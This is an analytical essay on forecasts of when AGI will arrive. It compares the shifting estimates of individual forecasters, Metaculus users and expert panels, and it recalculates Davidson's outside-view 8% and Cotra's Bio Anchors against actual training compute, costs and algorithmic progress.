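Kokotajlo made the biggest change to his forecast before Davidson's report came out. In early 2020 he gave human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040, which suggests a median of about 2050. That November he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. This is a slightly different event, but the forecast implies a much earlier date for AGI. Someone who followed the field closely could therefore reach a forecast similar to today's from the evidence available in 2020, although hardly anyone else did.

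In 2021, Lifland held roughly the same forecast as Karnofsky, with even odds by about 2060. He discounted shorter timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety were likely to be those who already expected AGI soon. In July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, he moved to about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks GPT-4 was probably part of the reason.

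Timelines shortened again around the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1 and announced o3, models trained to reason at length before answering. Lifland moved his median from 2035 to 2032 that year, partly because AI systems did better than he had expected on a test of research engineering. In February 2025, the Metaculus date for general AI was April 2030, the earliest in the table.

Most of these forecasts moved later during 2025. Ryan Greenblatt explains why his did in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he gave a 25% chance that AI research and development, a milestone on the way to AGI or close to it, would be fully automated by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He had thought that much larger training runs might bring METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by the time GPT-5 appeared. The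 runs took place, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, so he lowered his figures to 15% and 45%. He cut the 2029 figure much more than the 2033 one because the sudden jump he had thought possible had not happened, while the steady growth in time horizons gave him some reason to expect that growth to continue.

The lengthening lasted less than a year. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland lowered his from five and a half to four and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years of human work to one.

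Lifland's median moved by 28 years between 2021 and the end of 2024, but by three years or less at each revision since.

The median date for weakly general AI has moved differently. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) records that it moved about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and July 2023, to January 2026. Since then it has moved about two years and five months later. The median was two years away in December 2024, and still about two years away in October 2025 and June 2026. Missing January 2026 is not much of an error, since that date was only a median, but a date that stays two years away for a year and a half shows that forecasters were too optimistic about something. AI capabilities improved greatly over that period, so the most likely explanation is that forecasters underestimated how long it would take for one system to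 pass this particular list of tests, and for somebody to run them.

In each AI Impacts survey, researchers have expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than in the one before. Portfolio gives their 50% date as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. (The 13-year change that Grace and colleagues report implies 2060 for the 2022 survey.) The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The latest survey took place in December 2024, when forecasters in general were most optimistic, so it can't show whether researchers also became more cautious in 2025.

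### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The same people can give very different forecasts depending on how the milestone is defined. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence at 2042 but the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years later, though the two milestones sound similar. In the 2023 round, according to Grace and colleagues, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, but the automation of every occupation didn't reach 10% until 2037. Their forecast for the automation of every occupation by 2036 was therefore almost the same as Davidson's 8%.

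Researchers expect AGI much sooner under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, describing AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. These figures are shares of a small sample, not probabilities, but few researchers in the AI Impacts survey can have thought its much stricter milestone was so near.

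Definitions don't explain the widest disagreement, however, which is between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The project's definition requires AI to match top experts, while the panel's only requires it to beat the 90th percentile and leaves out a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The project's members expect their milestone about 15 to 20 years sooner, even though it is harder in most respects. Part of the gap may come from the assumption, which some of them were already making in April, that nothing slows development down, and part from the panel's requirement that most of its own members come to agree. Those two conditions are unlikely to account for more than a few years, unless one expects a very long pause.

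Comparing Metaculus with the 2022 superforecasters gives a similar result. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which treats the two groups' definitions of AGI as the same, the superforecasters' median estimate is a 25% chance by 2048. Metaculus users in October 2025 gave a 25% chance by October 2028. Some of that 20-year gap must come from the three years of progress between the forecasts, and some from who was answering. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also criticises the site's definition of AGI, because the robotics test may delay the date even if AI can already do most office work, while none of the criteria require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

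Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether current trends will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when an AI model would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. Before it closed, METR had measured just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from three hours to eight in less than six months. An expert who says 2030 must either expect the trend to slow sharply or have formed that view before seeing the latest result. The superforecasters, who said 2028, also expected a slowdown, but a milder one.

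The experts have reasons for expecting delays. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes one who thinks radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and that jobs look easy to people who don't do them. Another expects bottlenecks in the areas AI hasn't yet mastered. These arguments are more persuasive about AI's effects on the economy than about what AI can do in principle. But the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a few that are hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI by decades.

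So far, though, the panel has underestimated progress on the questions that have been resolved. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and several others with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Todd had forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score was already 94% in September. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion, though he counts himself among those who underestimated progress. He also acknowledges that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet. This record is a reason to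 suspect that 2050 is too late, but it can't show by how much, since benchmark scores are weak evidence about the last and hardest occupations to automate.

The panel's own answers are not entirely consistent either. The institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of historical importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% that it would be more important still. Together, these give a 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's transformative AI by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. A few very high answers tend to pull an average above the median, which may explain much of the difference. Some experts may also think that AI can transform the world without being able to do every job.

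### The gap in odds

Percentages are a poor measure of how far apart two forecasts are, because the evidence needed to move from 8% to 20% is not a fixed amount per percentage point. Odds are more convenient. A probability of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, or 1 to 11.5, and new evidence changes odds by multiplying them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is coming by 2036 ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

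Moving from 8% to 50% requires evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. For example, a forecaster in 2021 who put AGI by 2036 at 8% might have thought that AI systems had a 58% chance of reaching their actual 2026 abilities by that year if AGI was coming by 2036, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. Learning that they had reached those abilities should move her to about 50%.

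The forecasts of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel require a much smaller change from 8%. Their probability is below 20%, and raising 8% to 20% (odds of 1 to 4) takes evidence that is 2.9 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't. If their actual figure for 2036 is 15%, the evidence only needs to be twice as likely. A figure of 15% would also be inside Davidson's plausible range of 1–18%, while Metaculus users are far outside it.

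There is a complication, because Davidson's 8% applied at the end of 2020 and most of six years have since passed without AGI. He said that his estimate for 2036 would fall to about 4% if 2028 ended without AGI, which implies about 5% at the end of 2026. Evidence about what AI can do must outweigh those years of failure as well, so its strength is better measured from 5%:

| Probability by 2036 | Whose forecast is close to it | Factor needed from 8% | Factor needed from 5% |
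|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI researchers in 2023, for the automation of every occupation | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | Upper limit for the panel's experts | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 50% | Lower limit for Metaculus users, for general AI | 11.5 | 19 |
| 75% | Upper limit for Metaculus users, for general AI | 34.5 | 57 |

Some of this evidence is not new, since people who took the AI of the time into account often gave higher figures than Davidson did. The survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky cited implied about 20% by 2036, as did Lifland's forecast of July 2022. Moving from 8% to 20% means multiplying the odds by 2.9, and moving from 20% to 50% means multiplying them by 4, for a combined factor of about 11.5. A reader who already accepted the researchers' 20% in 2021 therefore needs much weaker later evidence to reach 50% than a reader who started from 8%.

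The factors are also based on treating both forecasts as being about the same event, which is only roughly true. The panel's definition is easier to meet than Davidson's because it allows a lower level of skill and a higher price, so its experts would presumably give his version of AGI a lower probability than they gave their own. The AI Futures Project's definition is close to his on breadth and level of skill, but doesn't limit cost. The Metaculus tests could be easier or harder to meet than his definition, depending on how soon a robot can assemble the car.

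### How independent are the forecasts?

If several forecasters reached even odds from separate evidence, their agreement would be a strong reason to believe them. Suppose three forecasters each had a different piece of evidence that was three times as likely if AGI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't. Someone who saw all three pieces could multiply the odds by 27 (3 × 3 × 3). If all three forecasters had relied on the same METR chart, the right factor would be 3.

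Current forecasts are much closer to the second case. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's time horizons as its main input, and Greenblatt reasoned from the same measurements. This probably explains why Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Metaculus users all moved their forecasts later during 2025. In the project's update for the first quarter of 2026, both its members moved their forecasts earlier again, largely because of new measurements from METR.

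They also take account of each other's views. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague. In the August 2026 update from AI Futures Project, he estimates that the speedup AI gives programmers is doubling every five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months, but he chose the longer figure partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland attributes one of his changes, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Greenblatt first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers more closely and decided that he was near Lifland. He added that his views weren't very stable.

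Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt should therefore count as rather less than three separate opinions. Their influence on each other is not improper. A forecaster who ignored well-informed colleagues would probably do worse, and the group is unusually open about its influences.

The same caution applies to agreement between methods. The August update uses three methods to predict when AI will replace a company's programmers, based on time horizons, the speed-up AI gives to programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The methods use different data, but the same few people chose the uncertain parameters for each. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster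 in the update, thought the model was too confident. He lowered the chance that AI will replace the programmers by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Impacts survey draw on hundreds of people outside this circle, who see the same AI news but interpret it very differently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Both groups' forecasts have also moved toward earlier dates or greater effects. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their forecast for human-level AI 17 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. Among experts and superforecasters who answered the panel's question about AI's historical importance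 in both 2025 and 2026, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level on the scale and 11% lowered it by more than one level. This gives some independent support for a figure above 8%, but much less for one above 50%.

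## Which inputs to the 8% did worst, and what does the method give with better ones?

Davidson's calculation used three forecasts that later data can test: how much developers would spend on the largest training run, how much cheaper computing power would become, and how fast the number of AI researchers would grow. The spending forecast did worst. In 2025 a single training run cost about five times his conservative figure for 2036. But correcting the forecasts barely changes the result. With the real figures, and with the years since 2020 counted as failures, his method gives a roughly 3–6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

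### Spending on the largest training run

Davidson's forecasts for the cost of the largest training run by 2036 ranged from a conservative $100 million to an aggressive $100 billion, and his final mixture used $1 billion. He had good reason to call $100 million conservative, since spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, the cost of the largest run would have passed $100 million during 2023.

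Growth in training costs slowed a little after 2020 but remained far faster than the conservative forecast. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The $490 million estimate is about 107 times the cost of GPT-3 five years earlier, or a tenfold rise every two and a half years.

Combining his spending figures with the hundredfold fall he expected in the price of computing power gives the size of the largest run he was forecasting:

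| Training run | Cost | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million | 3 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | About $490 million | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Davidson's conservative case, 2036 | $100 million | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| Central case, 2036 | $1 billion | 6.5 × 10^27 |
| Aggressive case, 2036 | $100 billion | 6.5 × 10^29 |

Grok 4 thus used more than three-quarters of the compute in the conservative case for 2036, 11 years before that date. The central case has 13 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If that growth continued from Grok 4, a training run would reach the central figure in early 2027.

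Developers will soon have the hardware for it. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Jaeho Lee, 2025) projects that one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took at least 10^25 FLOP, so three months of training using the whole site would exceed Davidson's central figure. The hardware would therefore exist nine years early, though a company would have to give up every other use of the site during those months.

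Nobody outside the companies knows whether a bigger run than Grok 4's has happened. In July 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest known run, although a fivefold increase would have produced one of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or a developer has kept a larger run secret. RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), notes that companies often keep the exact amount of compute secret, and asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP, only twice Grok 4's total, before June 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the cost of the most expensive known run. In July 2026 that cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, so there is no public evidence yet of a run that cost $1 billion.

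The figures for Grok 4 are rough. Epoch AI based them largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and derived the cost from an estimate of how many hours the chips ran. The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would change the date when spending passed $100 million by less than a year.

### The price of computing power

A dollar bought about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP in GPT-3's training and about 10^18 in Grok 4's. On these figures, the price of computing power fell about sixteenfold in five years. Davidson forecast a hundredfold fall over 16 years, which is only about fourfold every five years.

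The sixteenfold figure may be too high, because different people estimated the two costs in different ways. Rental prices offer a rough check. To estimate OpenAI's training spending, Epoch AI assumed that renting an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Epoch AI converts training compute into dollars using a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the chip, but real training runs achieve only part of this. At 30–40% of the peak, a dollar buys between 3.6 × 10^17 and 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 5 to 15 times as much as in 2020.

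Davidson's price forecast was probably too cautious as well, though by less than his spending forecast. In his central case, he expected spending to rise by 2.3 powers of ten by 2036 and the price to fall by 2. By 2025, with less than a third of the time gone, spending had risen by 2 powers of ten, or 87% of the total he expected. The price had fallen by 0.7 to 1.2 powers of ten, or 37–60% of the expected total.

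### The number of researchers

The forecast for the number of researchers is harder to assess, because Davidson had to infer his 11% a year from the number of published papers, and other measures gave different rates. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year between 2011 and 2018, while one count of AI publications grew by 9% a year since 1980 but only 3% a year over its last decade. Attendance can rise because a subject is fashionable, and the number of papers may grow only because each researcher publishes more.

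Even a large error in the growth rate of researchers would have a limited effect. If the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until 2020 and then by 21% a year until 2036, counting trials in researcher-years would give an 11% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 8%. If the field had stopped growing in 2020, the chance would still have been about 5%, because the existing researchers would have kept adding researcher-years.

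Only a much more drastic change would have a large effect. If AI agents took over research and doubled the field's effective workforce every year from 2027 to 2036, the researcher-year calculation would give about 20% over those ten years. But treating an AI agent's work as equivalent to a person's requires looking at what AI can do, which Davidson's exercise ruled out.

### A short version of the compute calculation

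A simple formula shows why the errors in spending and price matter so little. Davidson's main compute calculation, which compares compute with research effort, is very nearly

chance of AGI by 2036 = m / (K + n + m)

The quantities m, n and K measure growth in training compute, in powers of ten. The growth still to come by 2036 is m, the growth since 1956, which has not produced AGI, is n, and the growth that would have given AGI an even chance, as judged in 1956, is K.

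K comes from the first-trial probability. A 1/300 chance in the first year implies an even chance of AGI after about 300 years in a typical research field. At a typical growth rate of 4.3% a year, 300 years of research multiply the total number of researcher-years by about 10^5.5. Davidson assumed that one doubling of research was worth five doublings of compute, so K is 5.5 times 5, or about 27. Compute would have to grow by 27 powers of ten from its 1956 level, to roughly 10^33 FLOP, for AGI to have had an even chance of arriving.

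By 2020, compute had grown by 17.7 powers of ten. The conservative case adds 3.3, so the chance is 3.3/(27.4 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 6.9%. The aggressive case adds 6.3, which gives 12.3%. The formula is accurate enough, since Davidson reports 7% for the conservative case and either 13% (in a table) or 12% (in a footnote) for the aggressive case.

The two biological anchors use the same formula with different numbers. K is about 18 for the lifetime anchor and 20 for the evolutionary anchor, which counts growth only from 10^21 FLOP. Combining all the parts with Davidson's original weights gives 7.4%, between his published figures of 7.3% and 7.5%. His aggressive inputs give 18%, as expected.

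In the main compute calculation, each tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training run by 2036 adds a little under two percentage points to the probability of AGI. A tenfold error in forecasting that compute therefore has only a small effect on the estimate, and a smaller one in the full mixture, which also gives weight to calendar years and researcher-years.

### The recalculation

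The size of the largest training run in 2036 is still unknown, so any recalculation needs a range. It can't just extend the recent trend of fivefold growth a year, which would lead from Grok 4 to a run of about 5 × 10^34 FLOP by the end of 2036. Even if computing power became another hundred times cheaper, that run would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, several times what the world produces in a year.

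Growth in training compute may slow well before money runs out. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, compute could grow more slowly after 2027. Without that third, fivefold growth a year would become about threefold, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

Three cases cover a wide range of possibilities:

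- In the slow case, the largest run by the end of 2036 is ten times Grok 4. This is what happens if the price of computing power falls tenfold and spending stops growing.
- In the middle case, it is 1,000 times Grok 4. If the price falls thirtyfold, the run costs about $16 billion.
- In the fast case, it is 100,000 times Grok 4. Even after a hundredfold fall in price, the run costs about $490 billion.

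The middle case is close to the amount of compute that Davidson called aggressive. The table gives each case's result at two dates. The 2020 figures are what he would have calculated if he had known the size of the largest run in advance. The 2026 figures assume that the year ends without AGI and that Grok 4 is still the largest run. Growth in researchers stays at 11% throughout.

| Largest run by the end of 2036 | Main compute calculation, from 2020 | Full mixture, from 2020 | Main compute calculation, from the end of 2026 | Full mixture, from the end of 2026 |
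|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central forecast | 8.8% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 times Grok 4 | 8.6% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | 12% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 times Grok 4 | 15% | 10% | 9.4% | 5.9% |

If Davidson had known future compute exactly, his 2021 estimate would have moved from 7.4% to somewhere between 7.3% and 10%. That is 7% to 10% to one significant figure, the only precision he thought meaningful, even though the largest run in the fast case is 10,000 times the size of the one in the slow case.

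Correcting only the errors that have already happened makes even less difference. The middle case does this, because from Grok 4 onwards its compute grows at almost exactly the rate Davidson expected, about a thousandfold in 11 years. At the end of 2026 it gives 4.6%, against 4.5% with his original inputs. The rapid growth of the past five years brought forward trials that he expected to happen later, and all of them failed.

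### Why the estimate falls while AI improves

In Davidson's method, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 can only fall as years pass without AGI, although people who have followed AI since 2021 would probably expect it to have risen. His calendar-year calculation gave a 16/379 chance (4.2%) of AGI between 2021 and 2036. After six more years without AGI, the chance is 10/379 (2.6%).

The failures have barely lowered the method's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years. The same calculation gave 2.7% at the end of 2020 and gives 2.6% at the end of 2026. Almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having ten years left instead of 16.

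Davidson had worked out part of this in advance. If 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Someone who accepted his method but was already sure in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away should therefore have said 4.6% then, and had no reason to lower the figure when 2025 ended as expected. (If compute grew at a steady rate, the figure would be about 5.0%. He may have assumed that spending would rise early in the period, which would leave less growth for later.)

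The method's oddest feature is that improvements short of AGI don't affect its estimates. If Grok 4 had turned out no better than GPT-3, despite using over 1,000 times as much compute, every figure in the table above would be the same. The method counts every training run that doesn't produce AGI as a failure, so a run that produces a much more capable system counts against AGI as much as one that produces nothing useful.

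This has a strange implication for secret training runs. Suppose a company revealed that it had already trained a model with ten times the compute of Grok 4, and that the model was not AGI. If the compute forecast for 2036 stayed at 1,000 times Grok 4, the full mixture would fall from 4.6% to 3.8%, because one of the three remaining tenfold increases would have happened without producing AGI. Most people would take the news as a sign that AI was moving faster than they had thought, and would probably raise their compute forecast for 2036, which would cancel some or all of the fall.

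Davidson also has a model that spreads probability evenly up to 10^41 FLOP. In this model, by contrast, each power of ten that passes without AGI raises the chance for the next one, because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining powers of ten. That chance was about 4.4% in 2020 and is about 5.2% after Grok 4. In the middle case, the model gives a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. It makes sense for someone confident that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. But replacing the evolutionary anchor with this model in the final mixture raises the estimate only from 4.6% to 5.4%.

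### Why faster algorithms lower the estimate

In the main compute calculation, faster progress in algorithms pushes AGI further away, although it should bring AGI closer because better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. This happens because of an input Davidson calls X, the number of doublings of compute that are worth one doubling of research.

He set X at five because better algorithms had saved about five and a half doublings of compute on ImageNet while total research roughly doubled. If the saving had come twice as fast, it would have equalled 11 doublings, and X would have been 11. Each doubling of compute would then have seemed less important relative to a doubling of research.

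A higher X raises K, and a higher K lowers the estimate. Davidson's own results show how much:

| X | Conservative spending | Aggressive spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

The calculation isn't wrong to make each doubling of compute count for less when research is more productive. The trouble is that it then ignores what the research produces. Trials are increases in the compute that developers actually use, so a better algorithm that makes the same chips do twice the work doesn't add a trial. Faster algorithmic progress reduces the value of every compute trial and adds nothing on the other side. (The researcher-year calculation doesn't make up for this, because it counts the researchers' time and not their results.)

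Davidson noted that a high X might surprise people who had heard that computing power was driving progress in AI, but he argued that the two were compatible. Research growing at 11% a year doubles about once every seven years, while compute growing fivefold a year doubles about every five months. Even if it takes five doublings of compute to match one doubling of research, compute can contribute more progress over a decade because it grows so much faster.

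X has almost no effect on the headline figure. The calculation that uses it has a starting weight of only 5% in the final mixture. At the end of 2026, with the middle case for compute, changing X from 1 to 10 lowers the full estimate from 4.6% to 4.5%. Algorithms have improved much faster than Davidson assumed, which is a real flaw in his method but doesn't explain his low estimate.

### Which input matters most?

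Spending on training was the forecast furthest from reality, but that doesn't make it the most important input. The next table starts from the middle case at the end of 2026, which gives 4.6%, and changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run by 2036: 10 or 100,000 times Grok 4 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Researchers since 2020: no growth, or 21% a year | 3.9% | 5.3% |
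| X: 10 or 1 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| First-trial probability: 1/1000 or 1/100 | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Kind of trial: calendar years only, or the evolutionary anchor only | 2.3% | 9.1% |

(The last row keeps a starting weight of 10% on AGI being impossible.)

Davidson found the first-trial probability to be the most important input, and it usually is within a single kind of trial. In the calendar-year calculation, for example, changing it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 from 0.9% to 5.6%, and forecasts of spending or research have no effect. The first-trial probability matters less in the full mixture because the two biological anchors, which supply more than two-fifths of the middle estimate, get their starting odds from brains and evolution instead.

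Large enough errors in the forecasts could therefore change the result more than the first-trial probability does. Taking the lowest values for both compute and researchers gives 2.4%, and taking the highest gives 6.7%, a slightly wider range than the one from the first-trial probability. But that range requires a 10,000-fold difference in computing power, as well as the difference between a field that stopped growing in 2020 and one that grew by 21% a year. A tenfold change in the first-trial probability has nearly as much effect by itself, and Davidson thought any value in that tenfold range was reasonable. The errors he is known to have made since 2021 have a far smaller effect, about a tenth of a percentage point in the middle case.

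The choice of trial has the largest effect. Epoch AI reached a similar view in its guide to the method, where it calls the reference classes and the upward adjustments from the other kinds of trial the most important parts of the method. New measurements of costs or researcher numbers can't settle this choice. Someone might sensibly want to put more weight on compute in 2026 than Davidson did in 2021, because larger training runs have since produced impressive systems. But that is evidence about what AI can do, which his rules exclude.

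Raising the first-trial probability further doesn't increase the estimate much either. Davidson thought a value above 1/50 would be hard to justify. At 1/50 the mixture gives 7.1%, only slightly more than at 1/100, because 70 years of failure count more heavily against a higher first-trial probability.

The full set of aggressive inputs behind his 18%, combined with the fast case for compute, gives the highest estimate, about 12% at the end of 2026. That is still below the rough upper limit of 20% for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and far below the 50% or more that Metaculus users give.

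Going from 4.6% to 12% multiplies the odds by about 2.8, while going from 4.6% to 50% multiplies them by about 21. None of Davidson's plausible inputs, separately or together, raises the odds nearly that much. If Metaculus users are right about 2036, most of the difference between their forecast and his must come from the evidence about AI's abilities that he deliberately left out.

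## Why did correcting the inputs change the compute-based forecast of 2020 so much?

Better data barely changed Davidson's 8%, but similar corrections shift another Open Philanthropy forecast from the same period by a decade or two. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, posted as a draft in September 2020, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Cotra thought developers could probably build transformative AI by making the neural networks of 2020 large enough, so her forecast isn't a pure outside view. But it drew on some of the same evidence as Davidson's estimate, and several of its inputs can now be compared with real data.

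### From brains to a date

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the first steps of the forecast. Cotra assumed that running an AI as capable as a person would take about 10^16 FLOP per second. She also assumed that each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network, accounts for about 10 of those operations, so the network would have about 10^15 parameters. Training a network takes far more computation than running it. For example, training GPT-3 on the sort of computer that can run it would take tens or hundreds of years.

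Cotra used the network's size to estimate how much computation training it would take, based on scaling laws, which indicate how much data a network of a given size needs. The amount of computation also depends on how long the network must run before it gets useful feedback. A network that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns by running experiments might get it only after days, and each example then takes far more computation. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long delays, then took a weighted average of these and the lifetime and evolutionary anchors that Davidson later borrowed.

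She then made three forecasts:

- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, until it came to 1% of a leading economy's output.
- The price of computing power would halve every two and a half years, so that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025.
- Better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result, by a factor equivalent to about 30% more computing power each year.

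Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If developers use twice as many chips and new algorithms need half as much computation, effective compute rises fourfold.

The first two forecasts imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Cotra expected developers to spend about twice what Grok 4 cost but get less compute per dollar, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

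In 2020 she estimated roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of 2050. (Other accounts of the model give 2052 or 2053.) Strictly, these dates are for when a training run becomes affordable, and somebody would still have to carry it out.

In August 2022, she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 roughly tripled. Her main reason was that she had required more capable AI than necessary. In 2020 she had imagined AI that could do almost any remote worker's job, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because AI systems could then speed up the rest of the work. She also thought AI research was easier to automate than other sciences, partly because so much computer code is available for training, and she gave more weight to the possibility that a language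 model of roughly brain size would suffice.

Her other reasons included the surprising benchmark results of 2021–22 and a corrected price for computing power in 2020. She did not cite a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, although she expected growing investment to speed up research. She therefore reached 2040 largely by lowering the target, whereas the later corrections concern how fast developers are approaching it.

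### The report card

Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors in 2023. It keeps the compute target but adds a feedback loop, in which AI systems do more and more of AI research and so speed up further progress. According to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. With his original settings, the model gave full automation of the economy in about 2040.

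In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander draws on a report card that John Crox made in 2025 for Davidson's model, using data from Epoch AI, and applies most of it to Cotra's model as well. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computing power well. They left out the lengthening of training runs, so actual compute grew somewhat faster than they forecast. Their large error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year rather than the 30% they had assumed.

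Together, these errors led the two models to put growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, when it was actually about 10.7-fold. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual yearly growth in training compute, before any gain from algorithms. Both uses could be right. If the forecast of 3.6 included a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, the forecast for compute alone was about 2.8, compared with an actual 3.6. In that case, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and the outcome on a logarithmic scale.

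People also cite a different comparison, between growth of 2.5 times a year in Davidson's model and actual growth of 12 times a year. The 2.5 comes from the model's original settings, in which training compute almost doubled each year and algorithms improved by a little over 20%. The 12 combines the same threefold gain from algorithms with roughly fourfold growth in training compute, instead of 3.6-fold. The two estimates of actual growth are therefore very close, and the comparisons differ mostly in the growth the models had forecast. The forecast growth depends partly on the period, since Cotra's inputs imply much slower growth after 2025, about 2.4 times a year.

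The effect of such rates is easiest to see over a fixed distance. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in these models as about 12 powers of ten. Counting from GPT-3 in mid-2020, that leads to about 3 × 10^35 effective FLOP, near the 10^36 that Davidson's model assumed. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers 0.56 of a power of ten annually, and 12 divided by 0.56 is about 22 years:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Powers of ten per year | Years to cover 12 powers of ten | Year reached |
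|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times | 1.08 | 11 | 2031 |

Even this crude division gives dates close to those of the full models. An error in the target matters less when growth is fast. If the true distance is 13 powers of ten, the date moves back by two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table and by one year at a rate of 10.7.

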